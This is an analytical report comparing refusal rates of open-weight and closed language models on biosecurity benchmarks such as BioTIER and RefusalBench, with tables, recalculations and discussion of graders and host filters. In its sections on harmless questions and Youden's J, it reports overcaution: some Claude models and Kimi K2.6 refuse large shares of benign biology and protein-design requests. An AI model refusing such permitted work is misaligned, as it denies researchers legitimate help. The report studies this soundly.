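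Open-weight models therefore seem to rank danger on roughly the same scale as closed models, but they mostly start refusing later, at a very high level of danger. Only ten of the 398 prompts were reliably refused (in at least seven of ten runs) by all 52 models, and nine of those ten came from the catastrophic group.

### Correcting the list of open-weight models

Marshall and colleagues list 11 open-weight models, but they wrongly include Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max and omit two models from the French company Mistral AI. Qwen3.7 Max is proprietary and available only through an API, according to VentureBeat's *Alibaba's proprietary Qwen3.7-Max can run for 35 hours autonomously*. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced Mistral Large 3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the company later released the weights of Mistral Medium 3.5 under a modified MIT licence. The third Mistral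 model in the test, Medium 3.1, is closed.

With these corrections, the panel has 12 open-weight models and 40 closed ones. Among the open-weight models, gpt-oss-120B is still the best and DeepSeek-V3.1 is still the worst. The open-weight group now looks slightly worse overall because both added Mistral models refused only about one dangerous prompt in ten.

Readers can work out from the published figures how many of the 398 dangerous prompts each model answered, counting a prompt as answered if the model refused it in six or fewer of ten runs. This standard is stricter than the average refusal rate because a model gets no credit for refusing a prompt six times out of ten.

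| Group | Models | Fewest answered | Median answered | Most answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 40 | 14 | 160 (40%) | 367 (92%) |
| Open-weight | 12 | 234 (59%) | about 330 (83%) | 379 (95%) |

Anthropic's eight most cautious models account for only part of the large difference between the medians. Leaving out all ten Anthropic models raises the closed-model median to 224 prompts (56%), still well below the open-weight median.

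The overlap is also large, with 15 of the 40 closed models answering more dangerous prompts than gpt-oss-120B did. Knowing that a model is closed helps a little in predicting how likely it is to refuse, but far less than knowing which model it is.

### How much of the gap comes from weight access?

Publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself change its replies, so the gap must come from differences in training, in the models' ability to detect dangerous requests, or in the filters around them. Weight access is one of many things that could influence any of these.

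The effect of open weights is hard to separate from the effect of the developer, mainly because most developers in the panel are represented by only closed or only open-weight models. All the models from Anthropic, Google and xAI are closed, and all those from DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI and Z.AI are open-weight. Comparing Claude with DeepSeek therefore means comparing two companies with different policies, and this would still be true if both published their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied 33 of the 52 models, and models from one company share much of their training and policy, so the panel has far fewer than 52 independent cases.

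Three developers have both open-weight and closed models in the panel, and these give the cleanest comparisons:

- Mistral AI's three models all refused between 9.1% and 10.2% of the dangerous prompts. The closed one did no better than the two open-weight ones.
- Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7 Max answered 297 of the dangerous prompts, and its open-weight Qwen3.5 397B answered 292.
- OpenAI released gpt-oss in the same week as GPT-5, in August 2025. The larger gpt-oss model refused about as often as GPT-5 mini, but 26 points less often than the full GPT-5 and 12 points less often than GPT-5 nano.

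Mistral AI and Alibaba show essentially no gap between their open and closed models. OpenAI's gap depends on which closed model is compared with gpt-oss-120B. The full GPT-5 is more capable than gpt-oss-120B, and OpenAI's filters may also have contributed to its refusals. Three companies are too few to show that weight access never matters, but these cases suggest that the choice of developer matters a good deal more. If being closed were enough to produce strong refusals, the closed Mistral and Qwen models should have refused much more than they did.

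Model age explains part of the difference in scores. Google's scores rose from about 9–12% with Gemini 2.5 to about 45–54% with the Gemini 3 models, and OpenAI's rose from about 11–26% with the GPT-4 series to about 47–73% with GPT-5 and its successors. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI improved much less. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the dangerous prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 322, while the number answered by Moonshot AI's Kimi models fell from 343 to 324. V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 were both recent when SecureBio tested them in June 2026, so the inclusion of old models doesn't fully explain the open-weight group's low scores.

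Model size has a less consistent effect. The larger gpt-oss model refused more than the smaller one, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused far less than the larger models in its family. But GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, refused more than GPT-5 mini. Other training choices can easily outweigh any effect size has.

The capability lag between open-weight and closed models seems a poor direct explanation for a refusal gap of 26 points or more. A stronger model should be better at recognizing a hazard in a technical question, but at least at OpenAI, a capability gain of about the same size as the lag didn't bring more refusals. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a newsletter, reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, though it notes that this uses a generous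 definition of catching up. On BioTIER, GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the dangerous prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% in May.

The case is stronger for an indirect effect, in which developers add safeguards once they judge a model to be dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day in May 2025 but applied its ASL-3 protections only to Opus 4. Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the dangerous prompts, while Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. Both models are closed, yet the gap between them is larger than the gap between gpt-oss-120B and the top-scoring model in the panel. Marshall and colleagues likewise attribute the spread among Anthropic's models to ASL-3.

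This comparison is BioTIER's strongest evidence that a developer's decision to protect a particular model can matter more than anything else about the model. It doesn't show whether the protection worked through training or filters.

The design shows only how often a set of deployed systems refused the same English prompts during a few months of 2026, and that the open-weight systems in this panel refused less. It can't show how much any open-weight model would have refused if its developer had kept it closed. Ideally, a test of that would compare open-weight and closed deployments of the same model by one company, or at least include many more companies, with similar models in both groups.

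The panel also no longer shows how high refusal rates in open-weight models can be, since Reflection AI later found three that refused more than 60% of the dangerous prompts.

### Refusing harmless questions

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most cautious models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and the other heavily protected Claude models answered between 86.3% and 89.4%.

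SecureBio interprets this as a problem of judgment near the boundary, in which the models refuse harmless questions next to dangerous topics but not ordinary biology. That is mostly right, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused some ordinary questions. It consistently refused 33 of the 144 harmless prompts. Of these, 23 were on the ten boundary topics (38% of the boundary prompts), and 10 were on other subjects, such as protein engineering and structural biology (12% of the ordinary prompts). Refusing about one routine question in eight is probably often enough for a biologist to notice.

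Over-refusal has since become more extreme in at least one model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports regular repeat runs of the benchmark. On October 29, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the dangerous prompts but answered only 37.3% of the harmless ones. By November 5 it was answering 56.7% of the harmless prompts, and its refusal rate on the dangerous ones had barely changed. Most of the other models that SecureBio tracked were steady over the same month.

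Discrimination takes both kinds of error into account. Some figures below are ranges because the published score for harmless prompts is itself a range.

| Model and test date | Weights | Dangerous refused | Harmless refused | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Closed | 94.9% | 11–14% | 81–84 points |
| Grok 4.20, May | Closed | 80.2% | 2–5% | 75–78 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, April | Closed | 96.4% | 23.7% | 73 points |
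| GPT-5, April | Closed | 73.4% | 0–2% | 71–73 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5, November 5 | Closed | about 99% | 43.3% | about 56 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, June | Open | 47.1% | 0–2% | 45–47 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 29 | Closed | about 99% | 62.7% | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, May | Open | 5.6% | 0–2% | 4–6 points |

On this measure, GPT-5 roughly ties with Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though its refusal rate on dangerous prompts is 23 points lower. The best open-weight model in the original panel is far behind the best closed models, so the closed models' lead doesn't come just from refusing everything that mentions a virus. But in late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 separated dangerous from harmless prompts less well than gpt-oss-120B had in June. A strict closed model can therefore be safer against misuse but worse at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

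Discrimination gives the two errors equal weight, which is questionable here. Someone worried mainly about a pandemic might accept many refused homework questions to prevent one piece of weapons advice, while someone who thinks most of the dangerous answers would be useless anyway might accept more of them to have fewer homework questions refused.

Open-weight models sometimes refused harmless prompts too, even when they provided very little protection against dangerous ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 refused between 2% and 5% of the harmless prompts, about the same as Grok 4.20, but it answered 343 of the 398 dangerous ones, while Grok answered 86.

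### A topic that nearly every model answers

On one topic in the catastrophic group, 36 of the 52 models answered every prompt, including all 12 open-weight models and 24 of the closed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most prompts on this topic but still answered half. Marshall and colleagues withhold the topic's name for safety reasons.

The topic makes up only about 3% of the dangerous prompts, so it hardly affects the overall scores. It matters much more for the most cautious models, because they make few other mistakes. It accounts for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four top scorers answered.

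A high average refusal rate does not guarantee even protection across topics. A closed model that refuses 95% of dangerous prompts may refuse almost everything on most topics and very little on one, and the high average does not stop an attacker interested in that topic. The causes could include similar training data, similar policies, or a disagreement between SecureBio's experts and the developers about how dangerous the topic is. The refusal rates don't show which of these is responsible, but they do show that keeping the weights private was not enough to prevent the problem.

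### Limits of the scores

BioTIER doesn't grade the quality of answers, so its scores can't be used to rank the 52 models by risk. For the same reason, Marshall and colleagues describe the scores as an upper limit on access to information, not as estimates of how much a model would help an attacker. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95% of the dangerous prompts, but some of its answers may have been vague or wrong in ways that would waste an attacker's time. A strong model that answers only a few prompts could be more useful to an attacker, since a few accurate answers could help more than hundreds of poor ones.

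All the prompts are in English. Marshall and colleagues plan to add other languages, longer conversations and jailbreaks.

Several AI companies helped fund the benchmark's development, as did Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving, two funders of biosecurity work. Marshall and colleagues report that the funders had no say in the prompts, methods or analysis and didn't see the manuscript before submission. The scores show little sign of favouritism, as they vary widely and some of the largest companies did poorly. SecureBio also withheld a separate set of prompts, which should help it detect whether developers have trained on the ones it shares with them.

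Developers still learn about their models from the benchmark, and SecureBio used it again in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Some of the original scores went out of date quickly. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four closed models in July, the scores of three had changed by 12 to 28 points.

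## Matched research prompts and openly harmful requests (RefusalBench)

RefusalBench, a May 2026 test of 19 models, puts 15 openly harmful requests in a separate set, whereas BioTIER mixes blatant misuse requests with subtler ones. On average, closed models refused those 15 requests 76% of the time and open-weight models refused them 45% of the time. Each group included at least one model that always refused and one that refused less than 10% of the time.

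### Research prompts at three levels of risk

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, mainly wanted to know which models would help with legitimate protein design. They wrote 141 research prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in a set ask for the same task, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, but the target changes:

- Benign: a human protein with no biosecurity flag.
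- Borderline: a protein from an organism that needs a high-containment laboratory (biosafety level 3) or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
- Dual-use: a toxin, or a protein from an organism that is on the US control list or needs the highest level of containment.

If a model answers the benign version and refuses the dual-use one, the target is the most likely reason. The phrasing and the named software also vary a little in the published example, but prompt length didn't differ significantly between the three levels, and no technical keyword appeared at only one of them.

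Even the dual-use prompts are not misuse requests. They keep a research context, and a protein that binds a toxin, for example, could become a treatment or a diagnostic test. A model therefore isn't necessarily unsafe for answering them or right to refuse them. These 141 prompts measure how cautious a model is around dangerous organisms, not how it responds to someone who plainly asks for help causing harm.

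Weidener and colleagues ran every prompt five times on each model. A short system prompt told the model to act as a computational biology assistant and answer as completely as possible. Three language models then sorted each reply into one of five classes: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (a deflection, or an answer to a narrower question), direct refusal, and non-responsive. The results tables count both direct and indirect refusals as "strict" refusals, although the methods section defines refusal differently. In the tables, the overall strict refusal rate ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

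### Fifteen openly harmful requests

The separate control set is the only part of RefusalBench that tests how models respond to direct misuse requests. Each of its 15 prompts concerns a high-risk target, is openly meant to increase harm, requests a procedure, and mentions no defensive or medical purpose. Weidener and colleagues keep the wording private. They expect a well-aligned model to refuse these prompts at least 95% of the time.

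A simple program scored the control by searching the first 600 characters of each reply for refusal phrases. It counted empty or filtered replies as refusals. In a sample of 150 from the main set, the program and the three judges agreed 97.3% of the time on whether a reply was a refusal, but the sample contained none of the openly harmful requests. The program would also count a reply as a refusal if it announced one and then supplied the content, and it would not count a reply that avoided the request by changing the subject.

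OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42.1% of the dual-use research prompts but only 10.7% of the openly harmful ones. This odd result may be because the model sometimes changes the subject without saying that it is refusing. About a third of its dual-use refusals were indirect, and the program would probably miss refusals of that kind.

| Model | Weights | Openly harmful requests refused | Dual-use research refused | Benign research refused |
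|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 100% | 100% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 100% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 100% | 100% | 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 100% | 100% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 100% | 87.7% | 57.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 100% | 81.7% | 3.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 100% | 95.3% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 96.0% | 17.0% | 3.8% |
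| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Open | 89.3% | 6.8% | 0.4% |
| GLM-5 | Open | 73.3% | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Open | 72.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | Open | 48.0% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Closed | 45.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Closed | 10.7% | 42.1% | 4.3% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | Closed | 9.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
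| Mistral Large 3 | Open | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Each model was tested on only 15 prompts, with five runs of each. The published margins of error treat these 75 trials as independent, which puts a perfect score between 95.1% and 100%. But a model that refuses a prompt once will usually refuse it again. If the repeated runs add no new information, the lower limit for a perfect score falls to about 80%. With this correction, only the large differences in the table would still exceed the margins of error.

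### Grouping the control results by weight access

Weidener and colleagues didn't compare open-weight with closed models, so any such comparison has to be recalculated from their counts and depends on classifying each model correctly. Ten models are clearly closed. Of the other nine, the paper describes Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 3.3 as open-weight or open-source, Marshall and colleagues list Kimi K2.6 as open-weight, and Mistral AI released Mistral Large 3 under an open licence. The remaining five (GLM-5, MiniMax M2.7, Qwen3 Next 80B and the two DeepSeek models) come from Chinese developers that usually publish their weights, but Weidener and colleagues don't state whether these versions are open-weight.

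When the open-weight group includes all nine models, closed models refused in 571 of 750 trials (76.1%) and open-weight models refused in 301 of 675 (44.6%). Other reasonable calculations change the size of the gap, but closed models still refuse more often.

| Calculation | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 76.1% | 44.6% |
| Without the five models of unstated status | 76.1% | 48.0% |
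| Without Llama 3.3, an older model | 76.1% | 50.0% |
| Without Kimi K2.6 | 76.1% | 37.7% |
| Without Anthropic's four models | 60.2% | 44.6% |
| Each developer counted once | 67.1% | 49.2% |

The gap ranges from about 16 to 38 points. Counting each developer once is probably the fairest comparison, because Anthropic made four of the ten closed models and all four refused every time.

These figures don't isolate the effect of publishing weights. No developer has both open-weight and closed models in RefusalBench, so it doesn't allow the within-company comparisons that were informative in BioTIER. Every closed model is American and the Asian and European models are all open-weight, so differences between the groups could also reflect where the models were developed. The two American open-weight models don't resolve this, since Nemotron refused 89.3% of the openly harmful requests and Llama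 refused 1.3%.

Weidener and colleagues accessed every model as deployed, through a hosted service, and all of Anthropic's refusals in the control were filter blocks. Some of the closed models' lead may therefore come from software outside the models.

### Youden's J

RefusalBench's main measure of good judgment is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. It is calculated the same way as discrimination but written as a number between −1 and 1. A model that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that refuses nothing. With the dual-use prompts as the dangerous set, xAI's Grok 4.20 has the best score in the panel, 81.7% − 3.0% = 0.787. Kimi K2.6 refuses more of the dual-use prompts but scores only 95.3% − 91.5% = 0.038 because it also refuses nearly all of the benign ones.

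More refusals can lower J. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of benign research prompts, while Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Both models refused 100% of dual-use prompts, so J fell from 0.667 to 0.234. When each prompt is classified by the majority of its five runs, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused.

A model's ranking by J depends heavily on the choice of dangerous set. When Weidener and colleagues calculate J with the openly harmful requests instead of the dual-use research, some models move from near the bottom to near the top.

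| Model | Weights | J, dual-use research | J, openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Open | 0.064 | 0.889 |
| GLM-5 | Open | 0.085 | 0.729 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 0.038 | 0.085 |
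| GPT-5.4 Mini | Closed | 0.379 | 0.064 |

When dual-use research is the dangerous set, eight of the ten closed models score above 0.085, and no open-weight model does. When the openly harmful requests are the dangerous set instead, Nemotron and GLM-5 score higher than all four Claude models. Closed models then average 0.52 and open-weight models 0.33, a much smaller difference than in raw refusal rates.

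Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version because distinguishing between prompts with the same framing is harder and, in their view, more relevant to biosecurity. The openly harmful version is clearly better for measuring refusal of direct misuse requests. A model that helps with legitimate toxin research and refuses requests to cause harm would score near zero on the dual-use version, although many biologists would consider it ideal. Nemotron fits that description fairly well.

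Applied Scientific Intelligence's live results page, *RefusalBench*, ranks models by their scores on the openly harmful version and incorrectly calls this the paper's headline metric. The page also includes newer models. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 0.93, second only to Grok 4.20. MiniMax M3 scores 0.59, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.43 and refuses 57% of benign prompts. The company had to replace some of its judges for these models, so small differences between the newer models' scores and the original panel's aren't meaningful.

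### Differences between companies and between countries

The paper's largest statistical result is an odds ratio of 21.03 for refusal by Anthropic's models compared with other companies' models, after Weidener and colleagues adjusted for the task and the risk level. Odds are the chance of a refusal divided by the chance of no refusal. If another company's model refuses a prompt 20% of the time, its odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 21.03 gives odds of about 5.3, or a refusal rate of 84%.

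The uncertainty in this estimate depends on whether trials are grouped by prompt or by model. Grouping by prompt gives a 95% interval of 14.58 to 30.34, while grouping by model gives 5.70 to 77.55. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty because the regression used 12,684 trials but only 18 models, four of them from Anthropic, and running a model more often adds no information about how companies differ. Anthropic's models also refused every dual-use prompt, which makes a ratio hard to estimate. Without those prompts, the ratio is 12.91, with an interval of 3.43 to 48.64.

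The effect is large even at the low end. Weidener and colleagues attribute it to Anthropic's whole access path, not necessarily to training, because nearly all of the company's refusals carried the same policy label. Closed weights don't explain the effect, since the comparison group includes six closed models, and Amazon Nova Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused almost no research prompts.

RefusalBench found no significant difference between American and Asian models in how often they refused benign research requests (p = 0.393). The test had little chance of finding one, because it compared only ten American models with six Asian ones, and refusal rates within each group ran from zero to more than 75%. The confidence interval includes fairly large differences in either direction. The paper describes results for the only European model, Mistral Large 3, but doesn't test them statistically.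 Because the prompts were benign, the result doesn't show whether models from different countries refuse misuse requests equally often.

### Partial answers

Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial answers to at least 10% of them. Seven of these nine are open-weight, and the other two, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are closed. Gemini is the most extreme case in the panel. It answered 16.2% of the dual-use prompts in full and 64.3% in part, and strictly refused 17.0%. Counting partial answers as refusals would raise its refusal rate to 81.3%.

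Weidener and colleagues call this pattern "hedge-but-help", but it includes more than hedged compliance. RefusalBench classes any answer that leaves something out and adds caveats as partial. The judges linked only 175 (32.4%) of the nine models' 540 partial answers to safety policy, dual-use or biosecurity concerns. Many of the others may reflect doubts about the science or the model's own ability.

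The labels don't show how useful the partial answers were. One could contain a nearly complete protocol with a disclaimer, and another could offer only general background. Since the prompts were legitimate research, a detailed partial answer might be just what the user needed. A detailed partial answer to an openly harmful request would be much more worrying, but the control recorded only whether the model refused.

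### Why Kimi K2.6 scored so differently in BioTIER

Kimi K2.6 refused all 75 openly harmful trials in RefusalBench and 94.6% of the research prompts, but it refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER. Its BioTIER refusal rate and its RefusalBench dual-use refusal rate differ by more than 65 percentage points. For the other nine models in both benchmarks, the two rates are within 30 points of each other.

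| Model | Weights | Dangerous prompts refused, BioTIER | Dual-use research refused, RefusalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 45.5% | 17.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open | about 9–10% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | under 30% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | under 30% | 95.3% |

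Kimi's responses to the openly harmful requests are consistent with its BioTIER results. It reliably refused about 74 of BioTIER's 398 dangerous prompts, so it could refuse 15 blatant requests and still answer most of the subtler ones. Its refusals of benign research are harder to explain, because it refused 91.5% of RefusalBench's benign prompts but at most about 2% of BioTIER's harmless ones.

Prompt type explains some of this, because RefusalBench uses requests for practical protein design, while many of BioTIER's harmless questions are conceptual. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose similarly, from at most about 2% in BioTIER to 57.9% in RefusalBench, and Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 21.3% to 76.6%. But both models run behind their developers' filters. Kimi behaved more like these filtered closed models than like the other eight open-weight models, none of which refused more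 than 6.0% of the benign research prompts.

The system prompt is an unlikely cause. RefusalBench's prompt encouraged complete answers, which should lower refusals if it does anything. Weidener and colleagues also tested other system prompts on five models, though not on Kimi. Removing the system prompt changed a model's refusal rate by at most 15 percentage points. The only very large change came from an instruction to refuse when in doubt, which raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from about zero to 86.7%.

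The host is a better candidate because several companies serve Kimi. On April 24, 2026, nc-bench (2026), a site that publishes logs of model tests, recorded Novita serving Kimi K2.6. About an hour later, it recorded DeepInfra serving the same version, and another nc-bench run went to Cloudflare within ten minutes of that. Weidener and colleagues report using Anthropic's API, Amazon's Bedrock service and the marketplace OpenRouter, but they do not say which company ran Kimi.

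In a safety audit of the later Kimi K3, Anzen Research tested the model through both Moonshot AI's own service, which had an active filter, and the hosting company Together, which had none. If RefusalBench tested a filtered copy of K2.6 and BioTIER an unfiltered one, that would explain most of the conflict between their results. This is a guess inferred from a different model, and nobody has shown that it happened.

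Empty replies could also have inflated the control score, because RefusalBench's program counted them all as refusals, while BioTIER's graders checked the model's reasoning first. But in RefusalBench's main set, empty replies should have gone into the non-responsive class, which strict refusal leaves out. That class held only 0.9% of Kimi's dual-use replies, so empty replies can't explain the main result unless the judges or the software mislabelled them.

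Mislabelling on that scale is possible. In the system-prompt experiment, a replacement judge labelled many long, detailed answers non-responsive. DeepSeek R1's refusal rate without a system prompt was 93.3% if replies labelled non-responsive counted as refusals and 15.0% if they did not. The main test used different judges and shows no sign of this fault. Kimi's pattern of refusals across prompts was also closer to that of the Claude models than to that of most of the panel, which is some evidence against a random technical failure.

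The two tests were run about a month apart, with BioTIER's on June 8. The gap could affect the results only if a host changed its filters, its settings or the copy of the model it served. SecureBio takes day-to-day changes in BioTIER scores as evidence that providers keep modifying such outside safeguards.

A filter at the host, triggered by protein-design requests, fits the evidence best, though a labelling or software fault is the main alternative. Weidener and colleagues designed RefusalBench to save the text and response time of every reply, so those records should show whether Kimi wrote its refusals or a filter returned them almost instantly. Running the same prompts on a private copy of Kimi would show how the model responds without any host filter.

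Without such a check, Kimi's perfect score is weak evidence that an open-weight model can itself reliably refuse harmful requests. Nemotron's 89.3% is better evidence because the model refuses only 0.4% of benign research requests, so an indiscriminate filter or a fault that looks like refusal is unlikely to explain its score.

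## Newer open-weight models trained to refuse

In SecureBio's tests between April and June 2026, no open-weight model refused even half of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. Reflection AI later ran the same prompts on 13 open-weight models, including nine that weren't in SecureBio's panel. Three of the 13 refused more than 60%. One of the three is Reflection AI's own model, and at least one model scored much higher in the company's test than in SecureBio's. Even so, the three refused so much more often than the other ten that the difference is almost certainly real.

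### Results for the 13 models

Reflection AI sent each model all 542 prompts three times, without tools and at the model's highest reasoning effort. The table also includes results from the biological weapons part of the company's general safety test, which uses different prompts.

| Open-weight model | Dangerous BioTIER prompts refused | Harmful biological requests refused or redirected, general safety test |
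|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 77.1% | 87.4% |
| Beam | 64.6% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.3% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 35.9% or lower | 67.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 35.9% or lower | 65.7% |
| Inkling 1T | 35.9% or lower | 63.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.9% or lower | 63.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 35.9% or lower | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.9% or lower | 59.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 35.9% or lower | 57.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9% or lower | 52.4% |
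| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.9% or lower | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.9% or lower | 24.4% |

The top three are in the same order on both tests. Three outside vendors supplied the conversations for the general safety test, so the ranking isn't specific to SecureBio's prompts.

The other ten models do much better on the general safety test, where seven of them refused between 57% and 67% of its requests. This is probably because those requests make the harm more obvious. Easier scoring can't explain the difference, because that test is stricter than BioTIER about vague answers. The contrast is even clearer for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Its score on the RefusalBench results page implies that it refused about 93% or more of the openly harmful requests there, but it refused at most 35.9% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts.

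Most of these models have learned to refuse recognizable weapons requests. They usually answer technical questions whose danger is less obvious, either because they don't detect the danger or because their developers consider the answers acceptable.

Newer versions also refuse more. On the general safety test, Moonshot AI's Kimi rose from 52.4% (K2.6) to 63.0% (K3), Z.AI's GLM from 57.0% (5.2) to 65.7% (5.3), and DeepSeek's Flash model from 24.4% (V4) to 59.9% (V4.1).

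Biology was nevertheless the weakest of the test's 15 harm categories for nine of the 13 models. Beam was one of them, refusing 83.3% of harmful biological requests and at least 85% in every other category. This is consistent with Beam's training, which had no biology-specific step, though some categories may also have harder prompts than others.

Many people run compressed copies of open-weight models to save memory. Compression hardly affected how often Beam refused harmful biological requests. The two compressed versions refused 83.8% and 82.1% of them.

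### Muse Glimmer

Meta's Muse Glimmer refused most often. It was released on August 10, 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). It has 30 billion parameters and refused more often than models over ten times its size, so a developer doesn't need a huge model to get a high refusal rate.

Glimmer may have inherited some of its refusals from Muse Spark, its closed parent model. If so, safety work on Spark carried over to an open-weight model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes Spark's refusals on hazardous chemistry and biology as state of the art.

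Glimmer's model card has no BioTIER score. What it reports on biology is mostly about knowledge, with Kimi K3 included for context:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 41.5% | 58.9% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 52.3% | 59.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 37.0% | 48.0% |

Meta concludes that Glimmer is roughly in line with other models of its size and weaker than larger open-weight models, and is therefore unlikely to enable new threats. Glimmer's refusals therefore withhold somewhat less knowledge than Beam's do. Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the highest of the 13 models in Reflection AI's tests. A score of 31% beats the median expert, according to SecureBio. Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each scored 60% and refused far fewer dangerous prompts than Beam. Several knowledgeable open-weight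 models that seldom refuse are therefore still available, regardless of what Meta and Reflection AI do.

### Refusals of harmless questions

All 13 models answered at least 97.2% of BioTIER's harmless prompts, so none of the three leaders achieved its score by refusing everything. Beam had the lowest rate, at 97.2%, and the others answered between 97.7% and 100%. Beam's discrimination is about 62 points, compared with 75 to 77 for Glimmer and 59 to 61 for gpt-oss-120B. Beam's lead over gpt-oss-120B is too small to matter.

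Beam refused a little more often on difficult science. Its refusal rate on World-Class Biology, a set of 96 advanced research questions, was 4.9%, the second highest among the 13 models. A biologist would probably run into an occasional refusal but could still use the model.

### Why gpt-oss-120B has two scores

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused 61.3% of the dangerous prompts in Reflection AI's test and 47.1% in the earlier test by Marshall and colleagues. Both tests used the March 2026 version of BioTIER, so the 14-point gap must come from how the two teams ran the model or scored its replies.

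The number of runs, three per prompt against SecureBio's ten, explains very little of it. Even if the model refused every prompt with a probability of one half, which is when chance matters most, the standard error for three runs of 398 prompts would be

√(0.25 / 1,194) ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

For ten runs it would be about 0.8 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 3 points, but not one of 14.

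The two tests also used different graders. Marshall and colleagues used three closed models, while Reflection AI used Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120B. GLM-5.2 scored 33.4% in the first test and at most 35.9% in the second. Its score should have risen more if Reflection AI's graders were more likely to call any model's reply a refusal. Any grader effect would therefore have to be mostly specific to gpt-oss-120B, perhaps because it graded its own replies or gives many borderline answers.

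The rules for empty replies could well explain differences between the two tests' results for gpt-oss-120B. Marshall and colleagues had their graders read the model's reasoning when there was no answer, while Reflection AI counted an empty reply as a refusal if the request had otherwise succeeded. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) notes that the model shows its full reasoning. If it worked through an answer in its reasoning and then returned nothing, one test would record an answer and the other a refusal.

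Different token budgets could also contribute. Reflection AI allowed up to 65,536 tokens per reply, while Marshall and colleagues gave some models reasoning budgets of about 16,000 tokens. A model with a smaller budget is more likely to run out of tokens before it refuses. The two tests may also have used different hosts, with different settings or filters.

These causes could have acted together, and the published scores can't separate them. Having both sets of graders score the same saved replies would show whether the gap came from scoring or from how each team ran the model.

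### Comparing these scores with closed models

Reflection AI chose the graders and settings for a comparison that included its own model. Three of the 13 models also served as graders, so each had one of the three votes on its own replies. SecureBio's test has the same weakness, because its graders were also among the models it tested. Reflection AI reported that Meta's model beat its own, which is mildly reassuring.

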